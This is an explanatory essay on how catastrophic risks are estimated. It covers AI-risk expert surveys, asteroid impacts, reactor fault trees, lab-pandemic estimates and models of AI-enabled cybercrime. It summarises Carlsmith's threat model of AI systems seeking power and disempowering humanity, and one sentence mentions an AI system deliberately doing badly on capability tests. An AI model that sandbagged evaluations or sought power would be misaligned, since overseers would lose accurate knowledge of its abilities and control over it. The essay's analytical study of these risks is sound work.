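A low forecast that depends on future regulation is poor evidence against regulating. If a minister reads 2.9%, decides that safeguards are unnecessary and cancels them, the risk rises to 20%. Some of the institute's forecasters did expect smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose such safeguards before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

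Anyone judging a protective measure therefore needs two forecasts, one with no new protection and one with the measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives such a pair for 24 risks. In its "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, fell from 21.5% in the first scenario to 12% in the second. For harm from competition between AI developers or states, it fell from about 17% to 7%.

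These differences don't measure the value of any particular law. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

The baseline is also easy to misreport. The University of Queensland (2026) described business as usual in its announcement as a future in which "no action is taken" to reduce risk, but the experts had been told to assume that existing practices would continue. A reader who took the announcement literally might wrongly expect existing safeguards to reduce the risk below the published figures.

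### Two surveys and two kinds of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

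In the scoring grid published by MIT FutureTech, an outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm with no obvious monetary value, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". These outcomes are far from equally bad. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, then $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million-death threshold. Saeri and colleagues admit the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths.

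Losses could also pass $100 billion without any single disaster. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already did more damage than that every year. A risk that cost $20 billion a year would reach the new threshold in five years. One panellist, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, made a similar complaint about the lower levels. If generative AI put 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year out of work for a year, they would lose $10 million, ten times the threshold for "substantial" harm.

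The headlines left out most of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". But an expert who contributed to that figure might have been thinking of very expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody. Readers also can't add the 18 probabilities together, because an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one disaster could make others more likely.

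The Forecasting Research Institute separated small disasters from enormous ones in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month, LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

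The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Study | Outcome and assumptions | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, business as usual | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
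| Saeri and colleagues | The same harm, with pragmatic mitigations | 2030 | 12% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity, slow progress | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same catastrophe, rapid progress | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% (medians) |

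The median expert's estimate for 2050 is 62% when the threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. When the threshold is raised to the death of a tenth of humanity, the estimate falls to 1% with slow progress or 5% with rapid progress. The same panel gave all three estimates, so the gap can't be due to one study having recruited more pessimistic experts.

The two studies may agree more than their headlines suggest. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller LEAP event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031. A quarter of 62% is a little over 15%, which is close to many of the Delphi figures for a similar financial threshold and deadline. Saeri and colleagues point out that earlier forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

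The 2% from LEAP assumes slow progress and runs to 2100, and anyone who quotes it should say so. The figure for rapid progress by the same date is 10%. To combine such figures into one forecast, a reader also needs a probability for each speed. For 2050, the figures are 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and treated everything else as slow would therefore get 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2% by 2050.

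The Delphi study reported means and LEAP reported medians, which can differ greatly even when everyone answers the same question. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%.

### Breaking a scenario into stages

When a scenario is too large to judge in one go, people can divide it into stages and estimate each one. If every stage has to happen, then

P(all) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

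If a scenario has six stages, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has a 26% chance. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even though every stage is likely. If each stage has a 50% chance, the total falls to 1.6%. Engineers multiply probabilities in much the same way in fault trees, but they often have failure records for the parts on which to base their estimates.

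Carlsmith used six stages to examine one kind of AI disaster, in which systems that people have lost control of take power from humanity:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful skills such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
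3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the whole chain at about 5%, which he called a "highly-unstable" personal estimate. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He cared less about the number than about giving people an argument they could debate, and the stages help with that. The researcher Rohin Shah got 3% when he first used his own numbers, then raised it to about 4% after deciding he had underestimated the fourth stage. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he differed from Carlsmith mainly in being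 more hopeful about possible remedies, a difference that their totals alone would not have shown.

### Linked stages and missing routes

The phrase "given 1 and 2" is easy to forget. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six stages has a 95% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 5% chance. Someone who estimates each stage separately will give it 50% and multiply the six estimates to get 1.6%. But the whole chain has a 74% chance if control is hard and almost none if it is easy, so its overall probability is about 37%.

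Links between stages can also lower the overall probability. A trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth stage would alarm governments, and they might shut down the systems responsible before the fifth. An analyst who estimated the fifth stage without considering that reaction would overestimate the probability of catastrophe.

Multiplying stages also gives the probability of only one route to disaster. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking disasters that didn't fit all six premises, and Shah called the original figure a lower bound for the same reason. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post that presented the argument, thought even the higher total was far too confident, because an estimate of 5% means being 95% sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

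If a catastrophe could happen by three independent routes, each with a 5% probability, the chance that at least one of them happens is 14%. Having many AI systems raises the total risk in a similar way. A chain of events involving a single system is a poor basis for estimating the risk from many, because containing one system doesn't contain the others. Ten systems that each carried an independent 2% risk would together carry a risk of 18%.

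The choice of which outcome to break down into steps can also affect the estimate. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks how people might fail to avoid catastrophe, instead of how they would reach a state in which it was extremely unlikely. If reaching that state took six achievements, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 26% chance of getting there. Multiplying the chances of several steps can thus make either disaster or safety look improbable, though failing to reach lasting safety by some date is not the same as a catastrophe.

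Carlsmith accepted that dividing a claim into stages could mislead, but he replied in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving it whole could hide how many things had to go wrong. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises and also as a case for safety. Anyone who divides a claim into stages can do the same. If the versions give very different probabilities, that suggests the estimate depends on the framing.

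### When detail makes a story convincing

Adding detail to a scenario tends to make it more believable but less probable. "An AI system blacks out a national power grid" is at least as likely as "criminals steal an AI system and use it to black out a national power grid during a heatwave", because the second event is one way for the first to happen. People often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warned in *The Rise of the Futurists* that a vivid AI scenario will seem more likely to policymakers the more events it contains. The fallacy may also explain why researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a higher figure when the question specified a loss of control.

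The fallacy complicates the demand by Marcus and others for a full account of how AI would kill everyone. Such an account can show that a catastrophe is possible and give critics specific steps to challenge. But the exact sequence of events it describes is less likely than the catastrophe in general, and refuting that sequence doesn't rule out other ways the catastrophe could happen.

A vivid scenario can also draw attention away from other scenarios. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND research institute in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one encouraged leaders to keep weapons ready to fire at once, which made an accidental launch more likely. A simple precaution is to estimate the probability of the broad outcome first, then of the detailed versions, and to check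 that no version gets a higher probability than the broad outcome.

### Several totals from one set of answers

People who agree on the stages may still disagree on how to combine uncertain estimates of them. Bates, a health economist, tested this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. Bates adapted Carlsmith's stages and asked readers of online forums interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each, assuming that human-level AI had been invented. The 42 responses gave average estimates of 57% to 97% for the six stages. Multiplying these averages gave an 18.7% chance of an out-of-control AI causing a catastrophe.

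Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six stages, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher.

A low answer at any stage of a chain makes the product low, however high the other answers are. Suppose there are two stages, and half the answers to each are 10% and half are 90%. The possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9% and a mean of 25%. With six such stages, the mean is 1.6% and the median only 0.07%. The mean is higher because a few products are very high, while most combinations include enough low answers to make the product tiny.

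The essay's headline figure of 1.6% came from the geometric mean of the odds, not the mean or median of the results. Bates converted each of the 5,000 results into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplied the odds together, took the 5,000th root and converted the answer back into a probability. Readers objected that the ordinary mean of the same results was about 9.7%.

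The readers were right for most decisions. An insurer might cover a street where half the houses have a 1% chance of burning down and half have a 49% chance, and nobody knows which are which. On average, 25% of the houses will burn. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would go broke. An official who wants to multiply a probability by a number of deaths also needs the ordinary mean, although some people defend the geometric mean as a way to pool different people's opinions.

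Mixing answers from different people can also lower the estimate. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for all six stages and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer shuffles their answers, most runs combine some of the first person's low figures with some of the second's high ones, and the mean drops to 2.6%. Bates acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle" when stages were linked. Keeping each respondent's six answers together raised the mean from 9.7% to about 17%.

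The 51% also doesn't justify Bates's conclusion that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world. The spread shows how much a few dozen forum readers disagreed, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. The essay is more persuasive about what to research next. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave a total of about 30%, against 18.7% for the whole group. Most of the difference came from one stage, the chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group put at 57% on average. Research on whether people could contain such a system would do more to settle that disagreement than another survey of totals.

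## Estimating from past events, physics and accident models

Dividing a scenario into stages helps only if somebody can put a defensible probability on each stage. Astronomers come closest, because small asteroids hit the Earth often enough to count and the law of gravity lets them predict where a known asteroid will be decades from now. Reactor engineers can study many pump failures but few meltdowns. People who estimate the risk from laboratory-made viruses or AI-assisted crime have much less to count, so they fill the gaps with judgement.

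### From small impacts to large ones

American government satellites record the flash when an asteroid explodes in the atmosphere. *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) gives a formula that fits such records:

N = 3.7 / E^0.9

N is the number of impacts a year that release energy equivalent to at least E kilotons of TNT. About four impacts a year release at least one kiloton, and about one every two years releases at least ten kilotons, somewhat less than the Hiroshima bomb. Each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts about eight times rarer. Extending the formula to 10,000 kilotons gives about one impact every 1,100 years. The satellites have never recorded one that large, but *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022) gives a similar rate of about once in 1,000 years for an object 50 metres wide.

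This kind of formula is a power law. According to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), a power law describes fireballs well over roughly a thousandfold range of energies, but the exponent is very uncertain. If it were 1 instead of 0.9, the 10,000-kiloton impact would happen every 2,700 years.

The further people extrapolate, the more a small error in the exponent matters. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) starts from counts of objects heavier than 30 grams that hit the Moon, and extrapolates to objects 10 metres wide, about 260 times the diameter of a 30-gram object. Different published exponents give estimates of one impact of that size every 8, 14 or 140 years.

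Large asteroids may also behave differently from small ones. Some researchers had applied the impact probability of small asteroids to those more than 10 kilometres wide, the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, and estimated about seven impacts per billion years. Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, showed that large asteroids leave the asteroid belt by different routes, and that each is about half as likely to hit the Earth as a small one. Models that follow those routes give 0.5 to 1 impact per billion years.

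For asteroids more than 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact by counting asteroids instead of explosions. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million asteroids for 150 years, and three of them hit the Earth. That is a chance of four in a billion per asteroid per year. Telescopes had found about 10,500 real asteroids of this size, which the researchers took to be 46% of the total, so about 22,800 should exist. Multiplying that total by the chance per asteroid gives 9 chances in 100,000 a year, or one impact every 11,000 years.

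Three hits is a small number to rely on. Nugent and colleagues repeated the estimate with one hit more and one fewer, which gave a range of 6 to 12 in 100,000. That range is probably too narrow, since luck could plausibly produce three hits even if the true average were one or seven. Other estimates since 1941 run from 1 to 50 in 100,000, and two recent ones are both 4 in 100,000. None of the asteroids found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so the remaining risk comes from undiscovered asteroids and is 38% to 55% lower than the total.

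The two methods can give different estimates. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, counted 14 fireballs in 30 years from objects more than 7.5 metres wide, or about one every two years. Telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years. One possible explanation is that the gravity of the Earth or another planet tore a larger asteroid apart and left a stream of fragments that often hit the Earth. Chow and Brown found no evidence that this happened in the last 10,000 years or so, and only weak evidence that it happened earlier.

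Some of the apparent gap may depend on the choice of size threshold. Only two of Chow and Brown's 14 objects were more than 10 metres wide, so raising the threshold from 7.5 to 10 metres changes their rate from one every two years to one every fifteen. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) compares the methods at about 10 metres and finds that the survey-based interval is longer by a factor of about 1.7 or more, not ten. Even in the best-measured field, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of several for reasons nobody has settled.

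### The asteroid that reached 3%

Astronomers can make a much better estimate for a single asteroid once they have found it. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, two days after it had passed the Earth. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian group, calculated its orbit independently. They found about a 0.05% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

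More observations usually lower an asteroid's estimated chance of impact, but the estimate for 2024 YR4 kept rising, as Borzych (2025) recounts in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. In January, the NASA orbit specialist Davide Farnocchia calculated a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%, which it did by 27 January. It peaked on 18 February at 3.1% by NASA's calculation, 2.8% by ESA's and 2.3% by the Italian group's. The next day, observations from a large telescope in Chile halved ESA's estimate, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004% on 24 February.

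The estimated chance of a hit rose and then collapsed because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could be. We can picture its possible positions in 2032 as a line through space that crosses the Earth. If the line is 100 Earth-widths long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it, the chance of a hit is 1%. If more observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and it still crosses the Earth, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. The chance keeps rising until the line no longer touches the Earth, and then falls to almost zero.

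The 3.1% estimate was right given the evidence astronomers had on 18 February, so their later revision did not correct a mistake. When a 3% forecast is well founded, the event should fail to happen 97% of the time. Even a large rise in a forecast need not be surprising, because a correct 1% forecast can have up to a one-in-three chance of reaching 3% before the outcome is known.

Officials had agreed in advance what action each level of risk should trigger. The warning network must notify governments when an object more than 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. On 29 January it issued its first such notice outside an exercise, through the United Nations. The asteroid also reached level 3 out of 10 on the Torino hazard scale, a level that calls for public attention when a possible impact is less than ten years away.

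A separate group of space agencies has a threshold for planning a mission to deflect an asteroid. The asteroid must be more than 50 metres wide and have a more than 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. Asteroid 2024 YR4 was probably big enough, at 40 to 90 metres. But on 5 February the group decided that it was too early to recommend missions, because the asteroid would stay visible until April or May and waiting for better data would cause little delay.

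The orbit specialists still had to use judgement. They gave less weight to observations that lacked error estimates, left out those that relied on old star catalogues, and rejected a supposed sighting from 2018 because the asteroid would have been far too faint for the telescope to see. But these decisions made little difference, since three teams using separate software got answers between 2.3% and 3.1%. The smaller question of whether the asteroid would hit the Moon stayed open for another year. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that new observations ruled out a lunar impact in March 2026.

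### When nothing has happened yet

Many feared events have never occurred, so there is nothing to count. A clean record still limits how likely the event can be. If something has a probability p of happening in each trial, the chance that it doesn't happen in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n.

A hundred trials without an accident put a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the risk per trial. If the risk were any higher, the chance of seeing no accidents would have been less than 5%. The trials don't show that the risk is actually 3%, or that it is zero.

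NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing one before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/24, or about one loss in eight flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that some NASA managers had claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four flights were too few to support that figure. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68.

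The rule also assumes that the trials are alike. Challenger took off in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals that failed. Safe launches on warmer days were weak evidence that this one would be safe. For the same reason, twenty harmless AI models don't show that the twenty-first has at most a 15% chance of being harmful if it can do things the others couldn't.

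A clean record is even less helpful for events that would leave nobody to record them. If a million inhabited planets each had a 50% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone, about 977 would still have inhabitants after ten centuries. Historians on each of those planets would see ten safe centuries, apply the rule and conclude that the risk is below 30% a century. They would all underestimate the risk, because only planets that had escaped disaster would still have historians.

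Philosophers dispute how far people should discount their own survival as evidence that the risk is low. Nobody would be left to observe the alternative, but surviving so long is still more likely if the risk is low. It is safer to use a record that would exist whether or not humanity survived. The Moon's craters are such a record, whereas an impact on Earth large enough to end humanity would leave no one to study the crater. Physicists have used the Moon's long survival in a similar way to argue that particle colliders are safe.

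### How a fault tree works

Nuclear engineers had too few meltdowns to estimate the probability of an accident from past events, so they learned to estimate it from the failures that would have to combine to cause one. They use fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it, and event trees, which work forwards from one failure to what might happen next.

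Suppose a reactor needs electricity to cool its core. It loses its outside power supply once in ten years, and it has two backup generators, each of which fails 1% of the time. The core overheats only if the outside supply and both generators fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000 a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel. There is then a 0.1% chance that both fail together, and a 0.9% chance for each that it fails separately. The probability becomes

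0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00011,

or about 1 in 10,000 a year. The generators are exactly as reliable as before, but an accident is now ten times as likely. Adding a third generator would cut the first estimate to 1 in 10 million. It would hardly change the second one if the same flood could reach all three.

Such causes are easy to miss because they often lie outside the equipment engineers are studying. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators.

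### What the reactor studies got right

In 1975, the American government published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. Rasmussen's team examined two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites.

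Critics thought the study was far too confident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group reported in 1978 that the basic method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged the margins of error "greatly understated". It also criticized the study's treatment of common-cause failures and said the study's summary misrepresented its main text. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

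Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors were a greater danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, although it had not predicted this accident. The study was more useful for identifying what needed fixing than for estimating how often a core would melt.

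By the time of the Fukushima accident, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. If the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years had applied everywhere, the expected number of core-melt accidents would have been about 0.7. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made three, and the chance of three or more at that rate was about 4%. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five melted cores, or one per 2,900 reactor-years.

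That comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, whose team hadn't studied Soviet reactors or Japanese tsunamis. American reactors have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. The study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would give about a one-in-five chance of at least one, so the American record is consistent with it. But a single accident would also be unsurprising if the true rate were several times higher, so the record doesn't confirm the study's figure.

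### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had adapted deadly H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Supporters hoped that such work would help spot a dangerous strain in nature. Others feared that a researcher would catch a modified virus and start a pandemic.

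The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that risk in 2014. Records from American high-security laboratories showed four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Based on models of how flu spreads, they put the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this research. They combined this chance with a range of possible death tolls and got an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

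Fouchier replied in 2015 that work like his would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates of the yearly probability differ by a factor of about 3 million to 33 million.

Part of the difference comes from the reference class. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted accidents at many laboratories working with many microbes. Fouchier thought they should have considered the stricter precautions in laboratories like his. The objection is reasonable, but it can't account for much of the gap, because no laboratory has operated long enough to show that it is thousands of times safer than the rest. By the 3/n rule, even a hundred years without an infection would only set an upper limit of about 3% a year on the infection rate.

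Most of the gap comes from the precautions Fouchier factored in next. His staff had vaccinations and protective equipment, and an exposed worker could take antiviral drugs and go into isolation. Each precaution reduces the risk, and multiplying several reductions together soon produces a tiny number. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 33 billion takes the equivalent of about seven and a half tenfold reductions.

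As with the reactor's generators, those reductions multiply only if the precautions fail independently. Drugs and isolation both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If people fail to notice 1% of infections, those two precautions together can't cut the risk by more than a factor of 100, however well they work the rest of the time. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with deadly H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. The people who received it didn't know it contained H5N1, so they had no reason to take extra precautions.

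The 1977 flu pandemic also makes the figure of 33 billion years hard to believe. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. This suggests that research has already caused one pandemic, but it doesn't give a rate for Fouchier's work, which was a different activity and probably had stronger precautions.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is better supported, though its range is wide and it is based on only four infections. The record included few cases like the one that worried them, and there was also dispute about how readily a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people. A reader could reasonably lower their estimate by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but nobody has the evidence needed to lower it by a factor of ten million.

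The American government had meanwhile paused funding for some of this research and commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. In its 2016 report, Gryphon mostly avoided estimating the absolute probability of a pandemic, partly because there was too little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories. Instead, it compared modified viruses with natural ones handled in the same way.

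An unknown quantity that two risks share can cancel out when they are compared. Suppose nobody knows how often workers infect themselves, but a modified virus is five times as likely as the natural strain to spread from an infected worker and would kill twice as many people if it did. Its expected loss is then ten times as high, whatever the infection rate. A regulator can use this ratio to decide which experiments need the most protection, but not whether to allow any of them, because ten times a negligible risk may still be negligible.

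### Modelling crime that uses AI

Researchers have begun to apply the reactor engineers' approach to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method for estimating how much harm AI adds, and tested it on cybercrime. Their companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), contains nine detailed models of attacks.

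They begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The lists they used give 560 combinations, so they keep a small selection that past attacks and their own judgement suggest are important. Next they express the yearly damage from each scenario as a product:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They divide the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and running harmful code on its machines. Then they use crime statistics, incident reports and expert advice to estimate every quantity as it would be without AI.

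The fourth step is to choose a measure of what an AI system can do, in this case benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The fifth is to decide what a benchmark score means for crime. Experts suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI system can reliably do and estimate, for example, how often criminals with that system could write a certain kind of malicious software. Because suitable experts are scarce, language models are also used to simulate them. Finally, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges, multiplies them and repeats this many times to get a range for the total damage.

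| Input | Where it comes from | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | Past attacks and plausibility | Mostly judged |
| Attackers, attempts and damage without AI | Statistics and incident reports, with expert review | Partly measured |
| Success at each step without AI | Scattered statistics and expert review | Mostly judged |
| What the AI system can do | Benchmark scores | Measured |
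| How much that ability helps criminals | Experts, or language models playing them | Judged |

The benchmark score is the best-measured input, but it affects the estimate only through someone's opinion of what the score means. That opinion matters because the method multiplies several effects. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a yearly damage of $50 million. If AI increases all four quantities by 50%, the damage rises to about $253 million. If the true increase in each is only 10%, the damage is about $73 million.

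Murray and colleagues warn that some of their estimates rest on weak evidence. For a scenario in which a ransomware gang attacks a small business, they estimated a 50% chance that the gang would manage to run its code on the victim's machines, with a range of 20% to 90%, and noted that "source material is weak". They attached similar warnings to the next two examples they published, gaining control of the network and collecting files. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives a 4% chance of completing all three steps, and multiplying the high ends gives 77%. The true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but the whole attack has more than these three steps.

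To check their review process, they replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario with false ones and invented reasons for them. A cybersecurity expert, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three large errors. It also showed how little the statistics constrained the estimates. For one probability, the same finding, that 6% of one security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts, was used to justify both the original 50% and the false 85%.

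### Gaps in the AI models

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, and Murray was among their co-authors, so many of their criticisms come from people who want this kind of modelling to succeed. They say most current models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45.

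For simplicity, Murray and colleagues left out some of these links, including the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it becomes easier. They also note that all the estimates will be too low if testers fail to draw out what an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately does badly on tests.

Both papers also raise concerns about what the models leave out. Analysts can add a small probability to a fault tree for routes to the accident that they haven't thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero. Their choice of scenarios favours familiar crimes, and they expect to underestimate the total where a few enormous losses account for most of the damage. Participants in the workshop thought that many current models may actually give lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that an AI system is safe enough to release.

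The models' estimates may also be out of date within months, because defenders repair weaknesses and attackers change tactics, sometimes during a single attack. Even the comparison with crime before AI will become harder, because as criminals adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to count.

Using language models as experts is partly circular, because the systems that supply the estimates are closely related to the ones being assessed. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts gave similar answers when they based their estimates on either of two related benchmarks. This consistency doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because the simulated experts could all share the same errors.

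The largest problem for Jackson and colleagues is that AI misuse has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can compare a model of one with real cases. They suggest testing parts of the model instead. For example, researchers can give an AI system to some novice hackers but not to others, and compare the difference between the groups with the model's prediction. Murray and colleagues have already made one prediction that events could publicly prove wrong. One of their models predicts that once AI systems master a certain benchmark, the average gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. Security companies should be able to see whether that happens.

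Workshop participants also wanted several teams to build separate models. Two models might give different totals for the yearly damage but both show that better backups would prevent more of it than staff training would. A company could act on that ranking without trusting either total.

### Signs that the output is mostly assumption

Suppose an AI company reports that its new system has a 1-in-10-million chance per year of helping someone cause an epidemic. The company got this figure by multiplying seven probabilities of 10%. Two came from experiments, and staff estimated the other five in a meeting. If each of those five could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the result could be up to 32 times lower or higher, a range of about a thousandfold. Reporting the result as 1 in 10,300,000 would make it look more exact without narrowing that range.

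An outsider can look for several warning signs without redoing the calculation. One is that the company's staff can't say what estimate they would have given if a key statistic had been twice as high. Another is a very low total that depends on many safeguards but doesn't allow for them failing together. If the company can't name any result from the coming year that would change its estimate, it isn't using the evidence much now. And if a second team gets an answer a thousand times higher from the same experiments, the experiments did not determine the first answer.

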